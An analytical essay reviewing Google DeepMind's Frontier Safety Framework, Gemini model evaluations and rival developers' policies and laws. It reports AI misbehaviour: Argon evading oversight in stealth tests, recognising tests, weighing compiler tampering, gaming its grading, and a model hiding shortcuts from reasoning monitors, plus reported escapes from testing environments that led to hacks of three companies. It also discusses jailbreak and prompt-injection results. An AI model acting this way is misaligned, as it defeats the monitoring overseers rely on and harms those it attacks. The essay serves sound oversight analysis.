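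Google also ran extra cyber tests on the next two models in its cheaper Flash line, and both stayed below the critical level. For the other risks, it relied on the results for 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both justify this by saying that the new model was better at coding and at acting on its own, but had not improved materially in the areas the framework covers.

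Google said there was no material improvement, which is harder to accept for AI research than for weapons. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. On DeepSWE, which sets long software engineering tasks, they scored 49% and 12%. A model could improve this much and still be far from either ML R&D critical level, since those levels concern the pace of AI progress and the work of whole research teams. But scoring 1.5 times as high on machine learning tasks looks like a material improvement in an area called ML R&D. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google could have said that the improvement was real but did not undermine its earlier conclusion.

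### The first results for tracked levels

Google introduced tracked levels on 17 April 2026, but mentioned only critical levels in the cards for 3.5 Flash in May and 3.6 Flash in July. Under version 3.1, a model is acceptable by default only if it is below the tracked levels as well. Google may have checked this internally, but it did not state in either card whether the model was below the tracked levels.

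Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, appears to be the first Gemini card with results for tracked levels. It is also unusually clear. For each level, Google gives a short explanation and states that the model did not reach it.

Google had experts try to get dangerous CBRN help from the model in two scenarios, and compared the results with what people could find on the web. Some of the experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios, so Google decided that the model had crossed the alert threshold for the critical level. It had not reached the level itself, because on average it added only a modest amount beyond the web, and the experts had to steer it to get certain details.

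Google also concluded, "with reasonable confidence", that 3.7 Flash had not reached the CBRN tracked level. This reverses the expected order, in which a model reaches the tracked level first.

At least two sensible approaches could explain this. Google's CBRN levels concern people with low to medium resources, who may not know which questions to ask. Google could have treated the experts' success as a warning while judging that most of those people would not succeed. It may also require less evidence for a warning than for a finding that a model has reached a level.

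Google says that the model lacked the practical depth needed to complete the priority scenarios, but also that some experts obtained actionable information throughout both scenarios it tested. Google doesn't explain whether these are the same scenarios. Until it does, the tracked level can't be relied on as the first sign of danger from weapons, because a different warning came earlier in the level's first published use.

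The other results for 3.7 Flash were less close:

- In studies with human participants, the model had some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations, but it stayed below the alert threshold for manipulation. Google warned that such tests may understate what a model can do, and that an attacker could use it on many people at once.
- The model was about as stealthy as 3.1 Pro and had better situational awareness. It could tell that it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions.
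- It could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a full research project without human help, so it stayed below the alert threshold for AI research.

In September, Google DeepMind applied these results to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it said had not improved materially in any of the framework's areas. Google also made 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version with looser cyber safeguards. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says one of Google's security teams used this version to find a critical flaw in under two hours, which usually takes months. If Google's assessment of 3.8 Flash also holds for the cyber version, a model can save a skilled researcher months of work and still be below the cyber critical level.

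### Gemini 4 Argon's results

Argon's safety report has 217 pages and its model card has 14, according to the blogger thezvi, who reviewed both. The table compares Argon's results with those for 3.7 Flash from two months earlier.

| Level | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, critical | Not reached, but past the alert threshold | May be approaching it for biological weapons |
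| CBRN, tracked | Not reached | Ruled out for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyber, critical | Not reached, but past the alert threshold | May be approaching it |
| Harmful manipulation, critical | Below the alert threshold | Not among the levels Google says it may be approaching |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Not reached | May be approaching it |
| ML R&D acceleration, critical | Below the alert threshold | No significant end-to-end acceleration |
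| ML R&D automation, critical | Not reached | Some work automated, with humans still involved |

#### Cyberattacks

Google tested whether Argon could carry out 12 simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. Argon succeeded in all 12, while the previous generation of Gemini succeeded in five.

Argon completed all twelve attacks, so the test can't show whether it is only just good enough to pass or could handle much harder targets. If it had failed some, Google could have studied those failures to see what the model still lacked. Google will need more difficult simulations to measure its next models.

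The score doesn't prove that Argon has reached the critical level either. That level concerns additional severe harm from high-impact attacks in the real world, where a company's security staff may notice an intruder and shut down the affected machines. A simulation may have no such staff, and a mistake in it has no consequences for the attacker.

Argon is good at repairing security flaws, but rival models are about as good. Hindustan Times reports that it scored 68% on CWE-bench, which tests this skill, as did OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67%. The comparison is relevant to Argon's release because Google may consider rivals' models when it judges misuse risk. But repairing a flaw is different from carrying out a whole attack, so equal scores don't show that the models would be equally useful to a criminal.

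#### Biological and other weapons

Google's concern about biological weapons is "informational uplift", meaning that Argon might tell people things they could not easily have found or worked out themselves. Google could not rule out that the model was approaching the critical level in this way. It was reasonably confident that the model had not reached the tracked level for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

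The framework has one tracked level for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but Google usefully judged each kind separately. A single judgment would have hidden that one kind is much more concerning than the others. Separate judgments also help Google target its safeguards. If the main danger is in biology, a strict filter on all of chemistry would block many students and researchers for little benefit.

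Google also reports that outside testers who tried to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks unlocked under 1% of the biological sub-tasks. This figure applies to Argon with its safeguards, so it is no reason to lower the estimate of what the model, or a stolen copy of it, could do without them.

The figure is fairly reassuring about ordinary users of Google's service, because someone planning an attack would need help with several steps, and a jailbreak that unlocked one of them might be of little use. But the steps are unlikely to be equally important. If an attacker needed help with only one difficult step, a safeguard that failed on that step could be enough to make the attack possible. Users can also keep trying for months and share what works, while testers have limited time.

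#### Stealth and situational awareness

Argon passed 14 of 15 challenges that tested whether it could understand its surroundings and get around oversight, and Google could not rule out that it was approaching the tracked level. Argon seems to have a good deal of both necessary abilities. In August, 3.7 Flash had only one of them, because it noticed when it was in a test but could not get past the restrictions.

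These tests don't show that Argon would try to escape oversight on its own, so Google added two broader studies to the report. One assesses the model's inclinations, and the other is a "holistic" assessment of the risk that people could lose control of Google's models.

An incident outside the tests makes these studies more important. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cites a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Engadget doesn't name the models. A model could escape a badly sealed environment without stealth. But if the models belonged to the same generation as 3.7 Flash, Google would have reason to re-examine its August finding that 3.7 Flash could not bypass testing restrictions.

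#### Manipulation and AI research

Google did not include manipulation among the levels that Argon may be approaching, which implies that the model remained below the critical level. Google's manipulation assessment is about 11 pages long, longer than its assessments against the cyber and CBRN critical levels combined.

For AI research, Google studied how far its own models had automated the work of Google DeepMind. This suits the acceleration level, which depends on how much a model speeds up progress in practice. Google found that AI was automating some of the work, but humans remained involved and research as a whole had not become significantly faster.

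The two findings are compatible. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of a research project and a model makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 73% as long as before, because the other 70% of the work is unchanged. Progress becomes much faster only when AI can also choose experiments, interpret results and do the rest of the slow work. As AI takes over more of these tasks, speeding up the remaining ones has a larger effect, so Google can't assume that acceleration will stay small for long.

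### "Approaching" a level or reaching it

Google says in the safety report's summary that it can't rule out Argon "approaching" the three levels. thezvi describes the corresponding summary in the model card as saying Google "cannot rule out various thresholds," which would mean Argon may already have reached them. He also takes the report's main finding to be that the model's abilities are "potentially crossing key thresholds."

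The two statements mean different things. A company could be certain that a model had not reached a level but unable to rule out that it was getting close. If the model may already have reached the level, the company doesn't have that certainty.

Under the framework, a model that is approaching a critical level probably needs only a response plan. A model that has reached the level also needs a safety case, and for cyber or CBRN the recommended security level is 2+.

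I think the cautious reading is better for cyber, given the perfect score. If Google can't use its tests to distinguish a model just below the level from one well above it, it should apply the rules for a model that has reached the level. If the model hadn't reached it, the result would be some unnecessary paperwork and security. Google could also remove the ambiguity by returning to the format of the 3.7 Flash card, which has a plain answer for whether the model reached each level, and adding "possibly" as a third answer.

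In July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that no model had reached a critical level so far and that Google would not launch one that was reaching such a level without appropriate safeguards (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Less than three months later, Google announced a model that might be approaching two critical levels. Its decision to launch the model is consistent with King's promise only if the safeguards are good enough.

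### The staged release

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 but did not make it public immediately. The first users were a select group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Engadget explains that Fairwind gives governments and trusted partners access to Google's models with the most advanced cyber abilities.

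These defenders, and Google's own teams, could use Argon without its cyber safeguards. A filter that blocks requests for attack code would also obstruct a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it. Google planned to offer the model to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan next, and then to everyone else. The Indian Express reports that Google was also giving the US government access under a voluntary scheme and using feedback from early testers to adjust the safeguards.

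This first stage ended on 13 October, when Google updated the model card and published its account of the safeguards, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The defenders had a 13-day head start, but hospital software and some other systems take months to repair. The safeguards on the public version therefore have to keep protecting those systems long after early access has ended.

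The safety of access without safeguards also depends heavily on how well Google chooses its partners. An employee at a trusted organisation could misuse the model, or someone could steal that employee's login.

### The safeguards on the public version

Google uses several layers of protection, so a dangerous request has to get past all of them. thezvi describes the main ones but notes that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets.

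The first layer is training. Google filters the data that the model learns from, then trains it further on examples and feedback to behave safely. When someone uses the model, AI classifiers read the conversation and simpler systems check it for known patterns. Google also uses probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of danger and can sometimes detect a problem that isn't visible in the text. After release, Google watches for repeated misuse and can act against accounts.

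Layering filters helps because each one can catch requests that the others miss. If three filters each missed 10% of dangerous requests, and their misses were unrelated, only one dangerous request in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice, the misses are related, because a request written in an obscure code might get past every filter that reads text. The probes are valuable partly because they work differently and may miss different requests.

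Other measures address the risk that the model itself misbehaves. Google monitors Argon's written reasoning and its actions, and has a team that responds to alerts. It also looks for weaknesses in the environments where it trains the model. thezvi considers this search especially important because a model that succeeds by exploiting a flaw in training can learn to look for such flaws elsewhere.

Google also reports that Argon has become better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. It resisted these attacks "in most test scenarios", so some still worked. Even occasional failures matter, because an outsider who takes control of a model with strong cyber abilities could use those abilities from inside a customer's network.

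Google has published less about safety cases, which are important in the framework. The report has sections on the coverage of Argon's misuse safeguards and their resistance to jailbreaks, but no heading in its chapters on safeguards and misuse refers to a safety case. The evidence in those sections could form part of a safety case, but test results alone are not enough to make one.

It is also unclear whether Google protects Argon's weights at level 2+, above it or below it. The report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has sections on training, filters, account enforcement, control of the model and trusted access, but none has a heading about theft of the weights. Google also doesn't name a security level in its summary of Argon's results. This gap is significant because Argon is the first model to which the new recommendation might apply, and Google could name the level without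 describing any defences.

### Does Argon behave differently when it is being tested?

Argon recognises tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, much more often than earlier Gemini models, according to thezvi. He says it is unclear how much this awareness affects the results, and that the report contains evidence in both directions.

A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than usual. Argon's 12 successful cyberattacks still show ability, since a model can't fake an ability it doesn't have. But if Argon does poorly on questions about chemical weapons, it may lack the knowledge or be concealing it.

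The CBRN part of Google's report has a separate section titled "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". The cyber and manipulation parts do not, although Google may discuss the subject under other headings. Such a section would be particularly useful for manipulation, because Argon's apparent result there is reassuring.

Unusually good behaviour during tests would distort Google's assessment of the model's inclinations. thezvi quotes a case in which Argon considered tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. It wrote that doing so would make it "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and that it must not do it. The model made the right choice, but the reason it gave was how researchers would see it, so we can't tell what it would do if it was confident that nobody was studying it.

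Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. The first finding is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a temptation as a test has an obvious reason to resist it.

#### What its written reasoning can reveal

Google can look for such motives because Argon writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is readable by default, and Google considers monitoring it one of its most effective techniques. Argon can often defeat this monitoring, but it then does worse on hard tasks, so a complicated cyberattack might require too much reasoning for it to plan without leaving traces. Google's other monitors, which check what the model does, are therefore most important for simple actions with serious consequences, such as writing a single harmful line of code, which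 might require very little reasoning.

Training can also make the reasoning a less accurate record of what the model does. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its reasoning. Mentioned shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although much of it came from the model no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

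Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. It also avoids using alerts from its monitors as a training signal. These policies are sensible, but they may not be enough to keep the reasoning reliable. A model trained to give polite and harmless answers might start writing its reasoning the same way, even if nobody penalises the reasoning directly.

### Criticism of the tests

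Google designs most of these tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. It has an interest in results that allow it to release the model. The report includes independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, but the section that assesses Argon against the stealth and ML R&D levels has no heading for such testing. A model's awareness of tests could be most misleading at those levels, and a second team might notice problems that Google's researchers missed.

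thezvi praises the length of the report but says that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also accuses Google of spin. In his view, it compares Argon with 3.8 Flash on some measures and with 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always comes out ahead. He finds this clearest in the results for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Selective comparisons have less effect on the framework's conclusions, because Google has to compare Argon with a threshold, not an older model. But the thresholds have no published scores, so readers rely on older models to interpret the results. For example, twelve successful attacks is more informative when readers know that the previous generation managed only five. Google could avoid selective comparisons by using the same earlier model throughout and explaining any necessary exceptions.

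thezvi's broader concern is the move towards holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement. He thinks this works if the company takes safety seriously and fails completely if it doesn't. So far he has found the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable, but he says none of them is willing to commit to anything.

Google has a good reason to use judgement here, because Argon has already reached the top of the cyber test, and a fixed pass mark would be worthless on a test that no longer separates models. Google could still state in advance which results would change its decision, for example by committing to delay a release if outside testers unlocked more than a certain share of dangerous tasks. This would make it harder to reinterpret an inconvenient result later.

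Google says it expanded its reporting because abilities are advancing quickly and the risks require "greater transparency and accountability to the public." The longer report makes criticism like thezvi's possible, because a change of comparison would have been much harder to notice in a card with one line for each risk.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon

Google has since given selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, and released Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. On 23 November, Google DeepMind listed no model card for either model. Google normally publishes its framework results in these cards.

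Google may not have needed a full new assessment if it counts Carbon and Neon as versions of the same model as Argon, and the exception for small private releases might cover Carbon. But Google's main reason for relying on older results has been that the earlier model was safely below every level, and it can't say that about Argon. A modest improvement on a model that may be approaching a critical level could reach it, so Google should at least publish the quicker checks it ran on Carbon and Neon.

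## How do Google's levels compare with other developers' rules and the law?

Google recommends level 2+ to the whole industry, but its main rivals have their own standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

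Other policies are much less detailed. Naver, a South Korean internet company, was the only one of the twelve developers in METR's December 2025 comparison whose policy had no rules for protecting model weights. The table shows the point at which each company first calls for stronger security.

| Developer and standard | Trigger | Outside attackers covered | Insiders covered | Tier below the main threshold | Room for exceptions |
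|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, level 2+ | Critical level for CBRN, cyber or manipulation | Well-resourced attackers who are not states | Yes, with no stated limit | Tracked levels for CBRN and stealth | Google may accept lower security, for example if it matches that of similar models |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Non-state groups, and states using broad, untargeted methods | Ordinary employees, but not sophisticated ones or those working for a state | None | Anthropic may change individual measures if protection stays at least as strong |
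| OpenAI, "High" standard | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyber, or AI self-improvement | Outside adversaries in general | Inside adversaries in general | None | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival's are weaker, under published conditions |
| Naver | None | None named | None named | None | Not applicable |

### Anthropic's standard

Anthropic calls for stronger protection when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, it promises to maintain or improve on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

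Anthropic described the security half of ASL-3 as protection against non-state attackers. The 2025 standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It also covered state programmes that attack many targets with common methods, but not a state that designs a new attack for one target. The current policy refers to the ASL-3 protections without repeating this list.

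ASL-3 covers only some insider threats. Anthropic at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but in May 2025 it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk depended on large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, was more likely to cause that than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

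That reasoning works for an employee who sells the weights to a single buyer, but not for one who posts them online, where thousands of people could download them. Eleven months later, Google did the opposite and added insiders to its standard.

Anthropic also publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required Anthropic to have safeguards in place for each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026 because a company that paused alone might let less careful developers set the pace of development.

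Google makes a similar collective-action argument, but Anthropic makes an exception for a developer that is ahead. Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if all those with such models have strong ones. Google makes no equivalent promise.

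### OpenAI's standard

OpenAI requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in any of three areas:

- In biology and chemistry, the model gives meaningful help to novices trying to create known threats.
- In cybersecurity, it removes existing bottlenecks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- In AI self-improvement, it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

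The security must be in place while OpenAI develops the model, as well as after release. OpenAI wants it to stop "external and internal adversaries". That phrase covers any attacker, from a lone hacker to a foreign intelligence service, so it doesn't indicate how strong an attacker the company expects to defeat.

OpenAI is more definite about its measures than Google. It says it "will require" several practices, including layered defences, strictly limited access, staff on call at all hours, and regular outside audits, while Google says only that its extra measures "may include" those on its list. However, OpenAI's practices appear in an appendix of safeguards that it calls illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the passages on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

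OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has more detail on theft. OpenAI lists approval by more than one person among its controls on access to unreleased weights, and says it restricts outgoing connections by default where models run. In 2024, Anthropic said it also planned to require several people's approval and grant only temporary access under its future ASL-3 measures, but it called that description non-binding.

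Google names similar controls only for level 3. On paper, its two closest rivals apply some protections at their first step that Google recommends only for AI research models, though Google may use them earlier in practice.

Some companies' policies commit them to even less than Google's flexible wording does. According to METR, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so it would be unlikely to break its policy by not using them.

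### When a company can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger protections to models that might not have needed them. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections, but it could not rule this out, so it introduced them as a precaution. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out.

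Google DeepMind has no such rule for critical levels. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon might be approaching two of them. If it had said the model might already have reached one, OpenAI's practice would have pointed towards the stricter rules, but Google's framework doesn't settle what happens in that case. Google could adopt its rivals' approach by adding one sentence, and the "cannot rule out" wording in its stealth level already works in much the same way.

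### Lower tiers at other companies

Other developers described risks below their main thresholds before Google did. METR's comparison lists a "moderate" level for Meta and "low" and "medium" levels for Microsoft. Microsoft rates a model's CBRN risk as medium if the model gives some help to someone with PhD-level training who is trying to develop a known threat.

By contrast, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because they had played no part in its operations. That is a reasonable objection to levels that change nothing, but a model that reaches one of Google's tracked levels must, at least on paper, pass a residual risk assessment before release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI review, calls this good practice and suggests that companies without something similar consider it.

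OpenAI has since brought back a lower tier in its governance framework, which has three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control. The loss-of-control tiers are useful to compare with Google's single stealth level:

| OpenAI tier | The model's ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|
| 1 | Shows basic situational awareness when prompted, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
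| 2 | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

Each tier also includes a level of general skill. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory, but the second tier marks the point at which a model can defeat monitoring of its reasoning. Google removed its threshold for that ability, Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, in version 3.1.

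### The EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's (2026) summary of the new AI laws lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety and security chapter. Signatories have had to comply since August 2025, and the European AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

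Each signatory must state in a "security goal" which kinds of attacker it will prevent from accessing or stealing its models. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who are not states. The signatory must then take adequate measures to meet the goal.

| Question | Code of Practice | Google's level 2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Which outside attackers? | Those who are not states | Well-resourced ones who are not states |
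| Are insiders included? | Yes | Yes |
| What about a model that copies itself out? | Counts as an insider threat | Not mentioned |
| Which models? | Those the Act treats as posing systemic risk, usually because of the computing power used in training | Those at a critical level for CBRN, cyber or manipulation |
| Who sees the details? | The AI Office receives the company's framework | Google publishes the definition |

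The two lists of attackers are very similar, but Google DeepMind doesn't cite the Code where it defines level 2+, and the GovAI reviewer doesn't connect the lists either. Google may have had the Code in mind, or it may have chosen the same attackers independently, since insiders and criminal groups are the obvious ones to add after RAND's SL2.

The Code has a wider reach because a new Gemini model can fall under it without coming near a critical level. Google must then protect the model against insiders and non-state attackers. For models covered by the Code, level 2+ therefore adds little to the list of attackers Google already had to address, though "well-resourced" describes the outside attackers more specifically.

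From August 2025, the Code required Google to defend its models against insiders, but Google's published recommendation for its misuse thresholds left insiders out until April 2026. Google may still have complied with the Code, because it could have set a stronger goal in the documents it gave the AI Office. Level 2+ may have brought the published recommendation closer to what the Code already required.

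The Code also requires measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Google's framework gives no test scores for its levels, so readers can't use it to check whether they meet this requirement.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer.

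SB 53 makes a company's own commitments legally binding, but it does not set a minimum level of security or name the attackers that a company must stop. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published framework, failing to publish a required document, or failing to report an incident. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. It is a far smaller share of Google's revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt Google more than the fine.

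The law enforces whatever a company has written, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer precise ones. Suppose Google protected a model at a critical level with security weaker than level 2+. California would have to show that Google had broken its framework, which would be hard because the framework lets Google accept any security level it judges adequate. If a rival had promised two-person approval for every request to use the weights, a violation would be much easier to prove.

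Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law also lacks a systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

California and the EU also have different rules for reporting the theft of weights. Under SB 53, a company must report unauthorised access to its weights within 15 days if the access leads to death or injury. Under the Code, it must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, within five days. The European rule is more useful for prevention, because a thief may hold a model for months before anyone uses it to cause harm.

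### New state laws and a possible federal one

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework and gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report most critical safety incidents.

Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, although its rules on frameworks and audits don't apply until 1 January 2028. Each large developer will then have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. METR notes that the auditor will check whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could confirm that Google followed its process for deciding whether a model's security was adequate, even if the decision was poor.

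The state laws may not last in their present form. The US government has said it wants a federal framework that could override them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of developments up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research organisation. The study also finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, which includes independent evaluation and security programmes. Such a law could set a common minimum for security, which SB 53 does not.

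### One document or two

Anthropic and OpenAI have each separated legal compliance from their voluntary policies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates Anthropic's compliance document to 19 December 2025. Anthropic says this document is for complying with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its governance framework, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework for the EU.

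Google appears to have kept everything in one framework. The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomes this and sees no need for separate documents, though this is not GovAI's official position.

With a single document, readers don't have to work out which of two sets of thresholds applies. OpenAI has two documents that define "severe harm" differently. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the governance framework, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count only under the governance framework.

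Using one document for both voluntary policy and legal compliance may also give a company's safety promises more legal force. If Google's framework is its SB 53 framework, breaking it can lead to a fine. Anthropic has a separate compliance document, so it could probably abandon a goal in its voluntary policy without risking a fine, unless the compliance document contains the same goal.

The case for two documents is that a company can be more ambitious when a missed goal isn't a legal violation. Anthropic's public plans for security research, for example, include "moonshot" projects that might fail. A company that could be fined for missing such goals might never publish them. But this only helps if the company uses the freedom to promise more, and readers need to know which promises are binding. Google could get much of the same benefit by marking some passages of its framework as goals.

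### Where Google asks for more, and where for less

Google covers more kinds of risk than Anthropic or OpenAI. It recommends level 2+ for a highly manipulative model. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI still discusses manipulation in its governance framework, but sets no tiers for it and prefers to monitor it after release. Google also includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its critical level. OpenAI treats these as a subject for research, and Anthropic's policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold either, although its compliance document covers cyberattacks.

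Google asks for less than Anthropic or OpenAI once a model goes well beyond the first weapons threshold. Its only critical level for CBRN concerns people with low to medium resources. If a later model could also help a well-funded team of experts create a new pathogen, Google would still recommend security level 2+. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such a model at roughly RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups, although it promises only ASL-3 or better for its own models. OpenAI goes further and says it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google labels its threshold "level 1", which leaves room for a second level, and the comparison suggests that Google needs one.

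Google also places fewer conditions on its exceptions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Google's framework requires neither this approval nor the public announcement that OpenAI must make.

The standards for AI research are harder to rank. Google and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4 for a model that can replace human researchers, but they define that model differently. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google's is a model that could do the work of "any team" for about what the team costs. A model that cost four times as much as the staff it replaced could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. A cheaper model that could replace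 only one team might reach Google's but not Anthropic's, depending on how Google interprets "any team".

The companies also measure acceleration in different ways:

| Company | How much faster AI progress must become |
|---|---|
| Google | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the change |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Five times as fast as in 2024, for several months |

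In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times as effective, because two years' progress would fit into one. Google gives no figure, so its level could be stricter or looser than Anthropic's.

Only Google ties its security level to RAND's levels, so the names "level 2+", "ASL-3" and "High" don't help much in comparing the standards either. ASL-3 and level 2+ can be roughly compared because they address similar outside attackers. OpenAI names no class of attacker in its framework, so readers can't tell from it whether the "High" standard is closer to RAND's level 2 or level 4.

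## Can outsiders tell whether Google follows the framework?

Outsiders can check some of what Google does under the framework, mainly the testing it publishes, but they have almost no way to check its security. In the framework's one-paragraph governance section, Google DeepMind says it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" that includes legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems.

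Google also promises to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the rules have become inadequate or that it isn't following them properly. Each review must cover the quality of the rules and Google's adherence to them. Outsiders would most like to see the findings on adherence, but Google promises only that its "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review them.

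Google may tell governments more than it tells the public. It aims to share relevant information with them if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This may include test results and its plans for reducing the risk, which would be useful if, for example, safeguards failed after a release. But a model doesn't trigger a warning if it only reaches a tracked level, or if it is dangerous and Google believes it has made it safe. Governments may therefore not find out in time if Google is wrong about its safeguards.

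In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI reviewer objects that Google doesn't say who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", which could be a panel of safety researchers or the executives responsible for the product. If the safety staff considered a model too risky and the product team wanted to launch it, Google could follow the framework whichever side made the final decision.

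The reviewer also criticises the role of outside experts. Google may involve them "as needed", but it doesn't say when it would need them, what they would do or what information they would receive. Anthropic has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions, and the reviewer suggests that Google publish similar reports on the overall risk from its models.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

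In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group, Gemini's head of product explained the omission on 3 April by calling the release "experimental". Google published the card on 16 April, when it released essentially the same model as a "preview".

Fortune (2025) described the missing model card as an apparent violation of promises Google made to the Biden administration in 2023 and to international bodies in 2024. Google denied breaking its commitments. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. Calling a model experimental may warn users that it makes mistakes, but it doesn't make the model less useful to someone planning an attack.

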